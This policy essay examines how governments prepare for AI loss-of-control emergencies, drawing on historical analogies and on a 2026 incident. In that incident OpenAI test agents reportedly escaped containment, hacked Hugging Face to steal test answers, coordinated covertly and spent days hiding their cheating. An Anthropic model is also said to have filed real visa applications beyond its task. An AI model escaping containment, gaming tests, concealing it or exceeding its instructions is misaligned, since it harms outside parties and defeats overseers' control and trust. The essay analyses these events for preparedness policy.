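People may also fail to recognize what an AI disaster means. One campaigner for a pause in AI development imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment and causes several thousand deaths. One hospital blames a power failure and another blames a faulty update. By the time investigators connect the cases, much of the public has settled on an explanation or lost interest. On this view, an event works as a warning only for people who already have an idea of what it would show. Most people who tried ChatGPT were impressed but stayed in their jobs. The campaigner left another career after trying it, having thought about language for years and already formed an idea of what a computer that could talk would mean.

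In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI system capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. They think any disaster that people survive will probably involve a much weaker system, and that people could draw the wrong conclusion from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares note that COVID-19 did not lead to a global ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although many experts thought a laboratory leak was possible.

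This is a stronger argument against relying on a disaster to stop AI development than against relying on one to improve preparedness. An emergency office that learned to contain a weak agent would still have gained staff, contacts and practice. Better preparedness also requires fewer people to understand what happened. A ban would need broad political support, but a few hundred emergency officials and engineers could write and test a response plan. The evidence from cities suggests that they might design the plan around the system that had just failed, which would leave them unprepared for a more capable one.

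### A disaster that comes too late

Even if everyone understood the warning, governments might by then have lost the means to act on it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 developments that would make it harder for governments to restrain advanced AI. He considers four reversible, including the growing political influence of AI companies, and six difficult to reverse, including the spread of AI chips to places no government can track. He rates the other five as almost impossible to reverse, including the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

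Barnett's argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training one of the most advanced models may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, and a government can find and monitor a data centre of that size. Once the model exists, a few chips can run it, and someone can copy it as easily as any other large file. Nobody can prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

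The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability is also falling, by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year according to estimates Barnett cites. At the slowest rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. At the fastest, it would need fewer than 170 after one year. A government that waited for a disaster before tracking chips might have to search ordinary office buildings as well as large data centres. Barnett thinks there may be no reliable sign that the point of no return is near, so he recommends acting early.

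He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. He asks whether the major powers could still stop dangerous development almost everywhere. His standard is demanding, and a government that failed it could still limit the damage from one runaway agent. But emergency planners would face some of the same problems. They can't isolate a machine they don't know about, and a model able to copy itself and avoid shutdown might spread before anyone had activated the plan. A chip register would therefore help an emergency response even if governments never agreed to restrain AI.

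### Preparing without an international agreement

Many of the obstacles in these historical comparisons are obstacles to treaties. A government can prepare for an AI emergency at home without persuading its rivals to do the same, as Britain's reforms after WannaCry and American reforms after Three Mile Island suggest. The table applies the main conditions from the two reviews to both treaty-making and domestic preparation.

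| Condition | For a binding treaty | For one country's emergency plan |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to several major powers | Makes agreement more likely | Not needed |
| A capable institution | An international body that rivals trust | A national agency with staff and authority |
| Agreement on the cause | Important, because governments may blame each other | Less important, because a plan can cover several causes |
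| Aligned interests | Among rival governments | Among ministries, the treasury and domestic companies |
| A ready solution | Draft terms and a way to check compliance | Contacts, procedures and powers to isolate machines |

Chatham House recommends building national capacity, along with draft agreements and channels between governments, to prepare for international action. Its argument that major progress may have to wait for a crisis is therefore much weaker for emergency planning than for treaties. A national plan would still need money and political attention, and the studies of disaster spending show that governments often neglect cheap and effective preparation even for hazards they know well.

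A national plan also has limited reach. Suppose a runaway agent copied itself from London to rented servers in four other countries. British officials could disconnect the machines in Britain within an hour if they had the authority and the right telephone numbers. To stop the other copies, they would need someone in each of the other countries to answer the telephone, believe them and have the power to disconnect the servers there.

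## Threats that governments prepared for before any disaster

Governments sometimes prepare for a danger that has not yet done any harm. In *Anticipatory Policymaking* (2015), DeLeo studied how American institutions did this, or failed to, for nanotechnology, pandemic influenza and climate change. He calls a problem anticipatory when people are concerned about it because they expect a future catastrophe rather than because of present injuries. Loss of control over AI is largely a problem of this kind. Birkland, who built his own theory on disasters, endorsed the book as a corrective to the idea that policymakers simply wait for a disaster.

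### Indicators and forecasts

Murphy reports in *Getting Ready for Disaster* that DeLeo thinks indicators are more promising for preparedness than focusing events or feedback on existing policies. For example, experts can use a series of case counts to forecast how a disease will spread while there is still time to act.

How fast cases rise seems to affect new laws as well as attention, according to DeLeo (2017) in *Information Matters…Sometimes*. Fast rises, such as the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic, almost always got attention, but advocates had no time to agree on proposals and build coalitions, and few new national laws followed. Officials often ignored slow rises, but when they did pay attention, substantial policy change was much more likely.

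This is mildly encouraging for AI, where incidents have so far accumulated slowly. But the evidence comes from a handful of outbreaks, and indicators are unusually easy to use in public health because few people dispute a count of deaths. DeLeo points out that people argue over measures of the economy and global warming. A count of AI incidents would probably be just as contentious, since someone must first decide what qualifies as an incident.

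Preparing for a disaster is also harder than reacting to one because the benefits are invisible. Officials who planned for avian flu could not show that their plans worked, because the pandemic they feared never came. A finance minister can always ask why scarce money should go to a problem that may not exist.

### Asteroids: twenty-one years from Jupiter to an office

In July 1994, fragments of Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 up to two kilometres across hit Jupiter and left dark scars in its atmosphere. The impacts harmed nobody, but they showed that large collisions still happen in the solar system. NASA's *How Historic Jupiter Comet Impact Led to Planetary Defense* describes them as a wake-up call. The Space Review's *US space policy and planetary defense* calls them a focusing event and says that policy would have advanced far more slowly, if at all, without them.

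The article's chronology makes the comet look a little less important. In 1990 a society of aerospace engineers published a paper on the danger, which prompted Congress to ask NASA for a study. NASA proposed an international survey in 1992, and a House committee held a hearing in March 1993, the same month that astronomers discovered the comet. So the policy stream was ready when the impacts came. Later in 1994 the House passed a bill requiring NASA to catalogue, within ten years, all comets and asteroids larger than a kilometre that cross Earth's orbit. The bill never became law, but in 1998 NASA set itself the goal of finding 90% of these objects within a decade. NASA met that goal at the end of 2010, according to Landis, Johnson and Fast in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*. By then Congress had set a harder target of finding 90% of objects at least 140 metres across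 by 2020.

NASA opened its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016, more than 21 years after the impacts. NASA has said that it created the office in response to a 2014 report by its inspector general, which found that the agency had located only about 10% of the 140-metre objects and would miss the deadline (*NASA will not meet goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids*, Physics Today, 2014). By then, a meteor had already injured more than 1,000 people when it exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013.

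Alarming events generally produced laws and targets, while funding grew when asteroid work helped with something NASA already wanted to do. NASA spent around $4 million a year on the search until 2010, five years after Congress had set the 140-metre target. The budget rose to about $20 million when the Obama administration wanted to find asteroids suitable for a visit by astronauts. The request for 2014 doubled that amount. The Space Review links the increase to Chelyabinsk, but in its request NASA tied it to a planned mission to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon. Both explanations could be true.

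The office now issues warnings, coordinates the government's planning for an impact, and would advise FEMA if NASA could not deflect an asteroid. NASA and FEMA have rehearsed such an emergency several times. Asteroid defence has therefore reached all six steps from mention to exercise, but its position is not very secure. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) found that one full-time civil servant, with help from one contractor, was overseeing the office in May 2025. NASA had found about 45% of the 140-metre objects, half the share Congress had told it to find by 2020.

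### Computer security: a president asks about a film

On 4 June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. Four days later, at a White House meeting, he described the plot to his military chiefs and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. According to *Dark Territory*, Kaplan's history of cyber warfare, Reagan's question led to fifteen months of memos, studies and working groups, which ended in September 1984 with a directive called NSDD-145.

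The White House directive *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) created a steering group of cabinet members and senior officials, with an interagency committee below it. It made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the national manager for the security of government communications and computer systems. It directed the government only to encourage, advise and, where appropriate, assist private firms, so Kaplan overstates its scope in writing that it put the NSA in charge of securing every network in the country.

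Vessey could answer within a week because specialists had known the answer for years. In 1967 the engineer Willis Ware warned that anyone who got into one part of a shared computer network could get into the rest. The chief scientist of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, begged his superior not to burden the project with security requirements. In about 1980 the screenwriters of *WarGames* asked Ware whether their plot was plausible, and he told them that officers who wanted to work from home sometimes left the military's computer open to outside access. Ware's direct warning had failed, but the president learned of the problem from the film.

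The film was not the only cause. NSDD-145 continued work begun under a directive from President Carter, and the Pentagon had already ordered the NSA to set up a computer security centre. In the summer of 1983 the FBI also traced real break-ins, including one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, to a group of young hackers in Milwaukee. *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by the privacy group EPIC, quotes an internal memo in which an NSA official wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive through the administration. This is compatible with Kaplan's story, since Reagan's question created an opportunity that the NSA, which had a proposal and something to gain from it, was well placed to use. The film probably explains the directive's timing better than its content.

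Members of Congress objected to the arrangement because it gave a military spy agency a role in civilian computing. In 1987 they passed a law that instead gave responsibility for unclassified civilian government systems to what is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In Kaplan's account, the issue then disappeared from high-level politics. When it returned about a dozen years later, after real intrusions, senior officials were shocked by a danger that their predecessors had already described in writing.

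### Bioterrorism: a novel with real attacks behind it

Bill Clinton had a similar experience with *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's 1997 novel about a genetically engineered virus released in New York. He asked friends and cabinet members whether they had read it, and took aside John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, to ask whether the plot was plausible, according to an account reproduced in Liptak's *Pathogen induced collapse*. On 10 April 1998 he met scientists and senior advisers at the White House. His press secretary said the president had wanted a thorough briefing on the subject, according to the USIS Washington File report *Clinton Leads Discussion of Genetics & Biological Weapons* (1998). In a passage quoted by Time, the scholar Martha Crenshaw attributes the meeting directly to the novel.

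Six weeks later Clinton signed a directive that appointed a national coordinator for counter-terrorism and infrastructure protection. He also asked Congress for almost $300 million more to defend against chemical and biological attacks, and in 1999 the government began to stockpile medicines for such attacks. The government prepared for this threat much faster than it did for asteroids.

This is also the weakest of the five examples of action without a disaster, because a terrorist attack had already taken place. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, in the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Richard Clarke, whom Clinton appointed as coordinator, later cited that attack and the cult's failed attempts with biological weapons as evidence that terrorists had already begun to use weapons of mass destruction. Congress had funded training for city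 emergency services in 1996, before the novel came out. The novel may have made the president care personally about a programme that already existed.

Critics thought this was a bad way to make policy. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) called the spending an exaggerated response to a work of fiction, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) also linked the administration's fears to the book. According to *Terrorists and biological weapons* (2016), the claim that bioterrorism was a huge threat became received wisdom despite informed dissent inside and outside the administration. Experts quickly dismissed the novel's virus as implausible. But the stockpile, which included antibiotics, was useful against other threats too, and the government drew on it after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed.

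### Pandemic influenza: a slow count and an old disaster

From 2004, avian flu spread among poultry in Southeast Asia and occasionally infected people. According to *Bird Flu* (Perspectives in Health, 2005), more than 140 million birds had died or been culled by 2005, and estimates of the deaths from a possible human pandemic ranged from 2 million to nearly 100 million. Only about 120 human cases had been confirmed worldwide when President George W. Bush announced a national pandemic strategy on 1 November 2005. He asked Congress for $7.1 billion, and it approved more than half by the end of the year.

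Two laws made the strategy last longer. A law passed in December 2005 protected vaccine makers from lawsuits over products for use in a pandemic, and another passed a year later put the health secretary in charge of the federal response to public health emergencies. The process took less than three years from the first of the new outbreaks. DeLeo treats it as his best example of a slow rise in cases that led to new policy.

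Bush had reasons to act besides the forecasts. In the summer of 2005 he read John Barry's *The Great Influenza*, a history of the 1918 pandemic, and came back from his holiday asking his staff for a plan. Hurricane Katrina then embarrassed his administration at the end of August. The country had also run short of flu vaccine the previous winter, and the SARS outbreak of 2003 was a recent memory. The forecasters were warning about the return of a disease that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918, whereas a disaster caused by a runaway AI would have no precedent.

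### The Year 2000 bug: a deadline

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might treat the new year as 1900. Specialists had warned about this for years before it became a political issue. A House subcommittee held a hearing in April 1996, and that July Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote to President Clinton and urged him to put someone in charge. Clinton waited until February 1998, less than two years before the date change, to create a council on the problem under John Koskinen, a former budget official.

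Being able to measure its own progress then helped the government greatly. Agencies identified more than 6,000 critical computer systems and reported how many they had repaired. Representative Stephen Horn, who chaired the House subcommittee, gave departments school-style grades, which put pressure on secretaries to avoid an F. Engineers could also trigger the failure in advance by setting a computer's clock forward, so a sceptical manager could watch his own payroll program go wrong rather than rely on a forecast.

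Federal agencies spent about $8.5 billion on the Y2K computer problem, and one government estimate put total American spending at around $100 billion. Companies had their own reasons to prepare, since they could expect lawsuits if they ignored a published warning. There were few serious failures when 2000 arrived, though the Pentagon temporarily could not process images from some of its spy satellites.

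People still disagree about what this proved. Some countries that spent far less also had little trouble, which suggests the Americans spent too much. But those countries may have depended less on old software, or benefited from repairs that American suppliers had made. Either way, the officials responsible got little thanks. A successful AI emergency programme would face the same suspicion that the danger had never been real.

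### Two sets of warnings that failed

In September 1999 a national security commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned that terrorists would probably kill Americans on American soil, perhaps in large numbers. Its final report, in early 2001, proposed a single homeland security agency that would combine FEMA, the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol. In March a congressman introduced a bill to create the agency. In May the new administration announced its own review of domestic preparedness under Vice President Dick Cheney. Congress had not acted on the commission's proposal by the time of the September 11 attacks.

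The commission had prestige, expertise and a finished proposal, but it had no measure that got worse each month and no deadline for action. Its proposal was also among the hardest kinds to carry out in government, because each of those agencies had a department and several congressional committees that would lose control of it. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created a department that resembled the proposal and went further. The commission's work therefore succeeded in softening up policymakers for the change but failed to prepare the government for the attacks.

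Pandemic planners failed even though they had rehearsed. In October 2016 British officials held Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic, and concluded that the country's plans were inadequate. When COVID-19 arrived, the government had completed fewer than half of the exercise's recommendations, partly because it had moved emergency planners to work on a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. The American exercise Crimson Contagion, which ran from January to August 2019, simulated the spread of a flu virus from China that killed 586,000 Americans. Participants were unsure which federal agency was in charge and found that money and supplies would run short.

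The American planners had little time to act, since their draft findings came out only in October 2019. But the government had also failed for a decade to replace most of the masks it had taken from its stockpile during the swine flu pandemic. Both exercises concerned influenza, so officials thought too little about how to stop a different virus from spreading. An exercise is the sixth and last step on the scale, but a government can take it without having properly taken the others. These two exercises did little good because no one had to spend money on the weaknesses they revealed.

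### What the successes had in common, and how AI compares

Four features recur in the successful cases, though only one of them is present in all five.

| Case | Something to count | Known date or physical model | Senior official personally persuaded | Existing office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Objects found, as a share of an estimated total | Orbits | Several members of Congress, but no president | NASA |
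| Computer security | Very little | No, though experts knew how to break in | Reagan | NSA and the Pentagon |
| Bioterrorism | Very little | No | Clinton | White House security staff and the health department |
| Pandemic influenza | Human and animal cases | Past pandemics | Bush | Health department |
| Year 2000 bug | Systems repaired | Both | Clinton, rather late | Budget office and each agency's computer staff |

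All five threats had an existing office that could take on the work. When a president was persuaded of a threat that offered little to count, the government acted quickly, but its response depended more on the president's interest or one agency's ambitions. Problems that could be counted were easier to keep under review after the excitement passed. In 2025, for example, auditors could still tell Congress exactly how far behind NASA was. These are only five cases, though, and people remember them partly because the government acted, while nobody has a list of the novels that presidents read but did not act on.

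The danger from autonomous AI is hard to quantify. NASA can estimate how many asteroids it has not found, but nobody knows how many AI agents have exceeded their instructions unnoticed. Reported incidents might rise because agents had become more dangerous, because more people were using them, or because companies had become more honest about reporting them. Governments could measure readiness instead, as officials in the Year 2000 programme did when they counted repairs rather than measuring how likely each program was to fail. They could report, for example, how many critical services can run for two days without their AI agents, or how many data centres have answered a test call at three in the morning. These figures would be useful even to officials who disagree about the danger.

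Nobody can predict the date of the first serious loss of control of an AI system the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. Forecasts of AI progress are guesses about inventions and human decisions. Tests give more direct evidence, because evaluators can show an official a model that resists shutdown, much as engineers showed managers a failing payroll program. But setting a clock forward reproduced what would happen on 1 January 2000, while an AI company's test usually involves an invented situation, and a sceptic can reasonably ask whether the model would behave that way in real use.

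Senior officials have occasionally taken the danger seriously, as Sunak did in 2023. That same year, President Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said after Biden signed his executive order on AI that the film had given the president more to worry about. The order was already well under way when Biden saw the film, so the film had at most a small influence on it. The order's repeal in January 2025 also shows that a leader's conviction has little effect after that leader leaves office unless it has led to a law or a permanent staff.

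Governments' biggest advantage in preparing for AI threats is that cyber agencies, standards bodies and, in Britain, a well-staffed AI institute could all take on emergency planning without a new department. This may also be a weakness, because agencies tend to treat a new problem as the work they already do. NASA paid for asteroid searches when it wanted a destination for astronauts, and the NSA's answer to the film *WarGames* was more authority for itself. A cyber agency put in charge of rogue AI agents may plan for hackers who use AI rather than for AI that acts on its own.

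### The nuclear analogy

Some people who worry about AI think these comparisons understate how governments will react. They argue that politicians could wait for a disaster before acting on threats such as oil spills or terrorism, because their own lives were not clearly at stake. A powerful AI system outside human control could kill everyone, including politicians, and there might be no smaller disaster first. They expect politicians to treat AI like a possible war with a rival power once they understand this. Nuclear weapons are the main precedent, because governments grasped their destructive potential before anyone had set one off. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, though they could not agree on the details.

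Leaders committed enormous resources to the atomic bomb before anyone had seen a nuclear explosion. Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939 about the possibility of such a bomb, and Roosevelt had a committee looking into uranium that October. In 1941, British scientists persuaded their government that a bomb was feasible.

The United States committed resources to building the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. Proposals for restraint had much less success before the weapon had killed anyone. In June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago warned of an arms race and urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to other countries before using it on a city. The government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Serious negotiations on international control began only after this disaster, in 1946. The United States did not create a federal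 civil defence agency until December 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb and war had broken out in Korea.

Leaders who fear for themselves may also protect themselves first. The American government built bunkers where the president and Congress could survive a nuclear war, while most citizens got leaflets and, at most, a basement marked as a shelter. Ministers could similarly secure their own networks against AI and leave hospitals to protect themselves.

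A later episode supports the analogy better. In 1983 American intelligence agencies picked up signs that Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. The agencies disagreed about whether the fear was genuine, but Reagan concluded that the Soviets might really be scared and said he wanted to talk to them face to face, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2013). Reagan, who could imagine his own side's destruction, changed his mind on the basis of ambiguous reports, before any missile had been launched. But no one had to persuade him that nuclear weapons worked, because he already knew what they did to cities.

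The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that by 1940 physicists had measured fission in laboratories and could calculate what a chain reaction might do. AI researchers have no comparable agreement on whether or how a model could permanently escape human control. A nuclear weapon was also plainly dangerous in a rival's hands, while many politicians see AI mainly as a source of growth and military strength. If self-preservation made politicians act before they were convinced about loss of control, they might try to build more powerful AI than their rivals. The nuclear analogy therefore gives some reason to expect governments to pay attention to AI threats early, but much less reason to expect them to prepare early.

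### Vivid stories in place of experience

A common objection to the nuclear argument is that people don't come to fear a danger by reasoning about it. On this view, most beliefs about danger are emotional and change when something visceral happens. People find it hard to learn from history and harder still to learn from abstract predictions, so politicians will not become alarmed just because it would be in their interest. Some who accept this still think a catastrophe is unnecessary, because a film, a detailed scenario or even a video game might make the danger vivid enough.

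Several of the cases above fit this view. Reagan had access to any classified briefing he wanted, but a film made him ask about computer security. In October 1983 he also watched *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. Clinton worried about a fictional virus, and Bush about a real one he had read about in a history book. The Year 2000 bug is the exception. Hardly anyone found it moving, but the government dealt with it because it had a deadline and a list of repairs.

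Fiction about AI escaping human control has been popular since at least *2001: A Space Odyssey* in 1968, but it has not led to any emergency plan. It may even have done harm by making the subject easy to dismiss as science fiction. *WarGames*, by contrast, showed something a teenager could do with a telephone and a home computer when it was released. Walter Parkes, who co-wrote the film, did not know he had influenced policy until Kaplan interviewed him decades later, according to *Screenwriter Walter Parkes on how fiction can inspire change* in The Christian Science Monitor.

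*WarGames* also influenced policy because one of its millions of viewers was President Reagan, who could demand an answer to the question it raised. The general he asked knew whom to consult, and the Pentagon official who supplied the answer went on to draft the directive. For a plausible novel about a runaway AI agent to have a similar effect, someone in government would have to be able to tell the president, within a week, whether the plot could happen and what to do about it.

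## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and the executive response

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers, so officials no longer had to rely on fiction to picture AI agents acting on their own. The agents did little damage, which makes the incident a good test of whether an event can put a threat on the preparedness agenda through what it reveals. However, the incident's effect is hard to isolate because other AI companies reported similar incidents in the following months and federal work on AI incidents had already begun.

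### What the agents did

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that AI agents had carried out thousands of actions in Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. The company went to the police without knowing who was running the agents. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own.

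OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could hack, and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks for the test. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but the containment failed and they reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke in and took them. OpenAI said in July that the agents had gone to extreme lengths in pursuit of "a rather narrow testing goal".

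More details emerged in late August, after investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents later joined the attack. In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu (2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. On these figures, about 7% of the agents took part, including more than half of those in contact. Painter also testified that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, and that the attack was an offshoot of a much more ambitious goal. OpenAI's July description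 therefore looks incomplete.

The incident was a loss of control in the sense that the agents did things their operator never intended, but people could still stop them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it on its own systems, and OpenAI deactivated the prototype.

### How well it fits the definition of a focusing event

The table sets the incident against Birkland's five conditions.

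| Condition | The July incident |
|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes, for everyone outside OpenAI |
| Rare | Apparently so in July, doubtful by October |
| Harmful, or revealing greater harm | Little harm done; greater harm revealed |
| Concentrated | Yes, mainly on one company |
| Known to the public and officials at once | Partly |

People inside OpenAI had less reason to be surprised. A staff member told Booth that models had broken out of test environments before. The day before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, it also described shutting down another internal system that had escaped its confines.

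Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the incident possibly the first of its kind, but by October Anthropic, Google and Meta had also said that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations or websites. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at the leading companies thought there could have been hundreds or even thousands of escapes over the summer. If so, escapes may already have been common in July but rarely disclosed. Undisclosed escapes would not have weakened the incident's initial effect, because officials can respond only to incidents they know about. Later incidents could have less effect, though, if Birkland is right that frequent events stop focusing attention.

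The incident did much less harm than the oil spills and hurricanes Birkland studied. The agents took test answers from a database and got into accounts on four other services. A week after its first statement, OpenAI said it had found no other activity by its models on the same scale. No hospital or power company lost service. Under the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, the break-in would probably rate level 1 or 2, too low to activate the full plan.

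The incident revealed a more serious problem. Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, asked what to expect from much more powerful models if this one could not be contained. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) concluded that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their tests.

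Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit the safety of systems in nuclear plants, was struck more by the companies' carelessness than by the agents. She told Booth that such test environments are notoriously insecure and fall far short of what would be considered safe in a nuclear plant. If she is right, the incident revealed a problem that companies could largely fix with ordinary good practice. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a non-profit that wants America to prepare for human-level AI, also favours better containment but thinks governments should prepare in case even the best containment is not enough. The two disagree more about future agents than about what happened in July. Emergency planners do not have to settle the question, because with either carelessness or superior hacking, agents that the developer has lost track of end up attacking someone else's computers.

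The incident fits least well with the condition that everyone learn of the event at the same time. The public and officials learned of an AI attack on 16 July, of OpenAI's responsibility on 21 July, and of METR's figures about six weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret, because Hugging Face made it public, but it could have kept quiet about its own part, since state reporting laws cover only much more serious incidents.

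The incident fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event about as well as Three Mile Island did, but it fits the AI safety community's criteria for a warning shot less well. It came early enough for governments to respond, and people attributed it to AI from the start, but there was nothing to film, so broadcasters had no equivalent of the pictures of oiled birds that follow an oil spill.

The competing explanations that Birkland expects also appeared at once. OpenAI argued that models with advanced hacking ability could help defenders find weaknesses first, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Delangue said that AI safety would come through openness and broad access to AI, which Hugging Face offers its users. In August, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, blamed both the companies'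 security and the government's oversight of AI in *Out of Bounds* (2026). OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident", while the observers Booth quoted described a loss of control. The second description leads much more naturally to emergency planning for autonomous agents.

### From monitoring to deadlines

The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*. The larger steps came more than two months later.

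On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition. The new term covers all AI, so an "SI incident" in a federal document need not involve a system smarter than people.

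On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which did not include CISA. The Washington Examiner reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead the task force. Its job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups, according to the announcement quoted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

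Anthropic soon disclosed an incident involving a model it was testing. The model had been told to complete a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so it found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. The Force responded that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their guidance the next day. This account comes from *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

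The White House said on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

The table places these measures on the six-step scale, counting each only so far as it concerns loss of control.

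| Date (2026) | Measure | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | White House monitors the incident | Step 1, a public mention |
| 29 September | Accord with AI companies | At most step 3, an official document; the commitments are the companies' |
| 29 September | Order on the name "Super Intelligence" | None |
| 4 October | Super Intelligence Force | Towards step 4, a named office, but for AI security in general |
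| About 9 October | Demand that developers disclose incidents | Step 1 |
| About 15 October | Michael to design a reporting process | Part of step 4, for reporting only |
| 16 October | Guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA | Step 3 |
| 3 December | Deadlines for safety teams and auditors | None; these are duties for companies |

A Senate subcommittee's hearing on 30 September was the second step. The executive branch has almost certainly reached the third step and is partway to the fourth. Michael's assignment is the most interesting measure because it gives a named official a task that includes failures of control. But designing a way to report an emergency is a smaller job than managing one. None of these measures clearly funds a government response or commits officials to rehearse one.

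The December deadlines may improve safety more than anything else in the table. An auditor who finds a badly supervised test can prevent an escape, and a company safety team may notice an escape sooner. The deadlines rank low here because they resemble regulation, although the companies agreed to them voluntarily. Even if a company has excellent auditors, the government may still not know whom to contact when the company's agents escape.

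CISA is not on the task force, though it helped write the guidance published twelve days after the task force was announced. Under the existing cyber plan, CISA would lead the effort to help hospitals if a runaway agent disabled their computers. Meanwhile, the developer might report the same incident through a process designed at the Pentagon to the task force, which is led by the intelligence chief. This could cause the same confusion over who was in charge that the Crimson Contagion exercise revealed.

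### What counts as a control incident

The guidance of 16 October gives the federal government a definition close to loss of control. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a "control incident" has three parts:

1. One or more AI agents take significant actions.
2. Neither the operator nor an adversary told them to take those actions.
3. The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator had imposed, explicitly or implicitly, to limit the task or to keep it under human oversight.

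A control incident can occur while a company is developing, evaluating or using an agent, even if it affects no one outside the company. An agent could cause one without hacking anything, for example by making unauthorised payments or operating machinery without permission. The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

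The agencies classify an event as a control incident when an AI system is the source of the trouble, and as a cybersecurity incident when a computer system or its information is the target. The attack on Hugging Face was both. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, but only within the test, so they went beyond their instructions when they attacked Hugging Face. The visa applications were only a control incident, since the model did not break into any system.

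This fixes a weakness in the national cyber plan's severity scale. An agent's escape to an outside server would almost certainly be a control incident even if the agent did nothing afterwards. The small firm's runaway deletion would probably count too, because it arguably broke an implicit rule and the hidden copy defeated human oversight.

The second part of the definition works less well for emergencies. Suppose a criminal hides an instruction on a web page, and an agent that reads it starts copying itself to rented servers. The agencies would treat the copying as instructed, so it would not by itself count as a control incident. The distinction is useful to researchers who want to know what agents do unprompted. But officials trying to shut down the copies would need the same contacts and powers no matter who started the copying, and they might not know who did for the first few hours.

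"Significant" is also undefined. The agencies ask each company to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they leave a common scoring system to future work. Until then, two companies could have similar incidents and only one of them would think its incident worth reporting.

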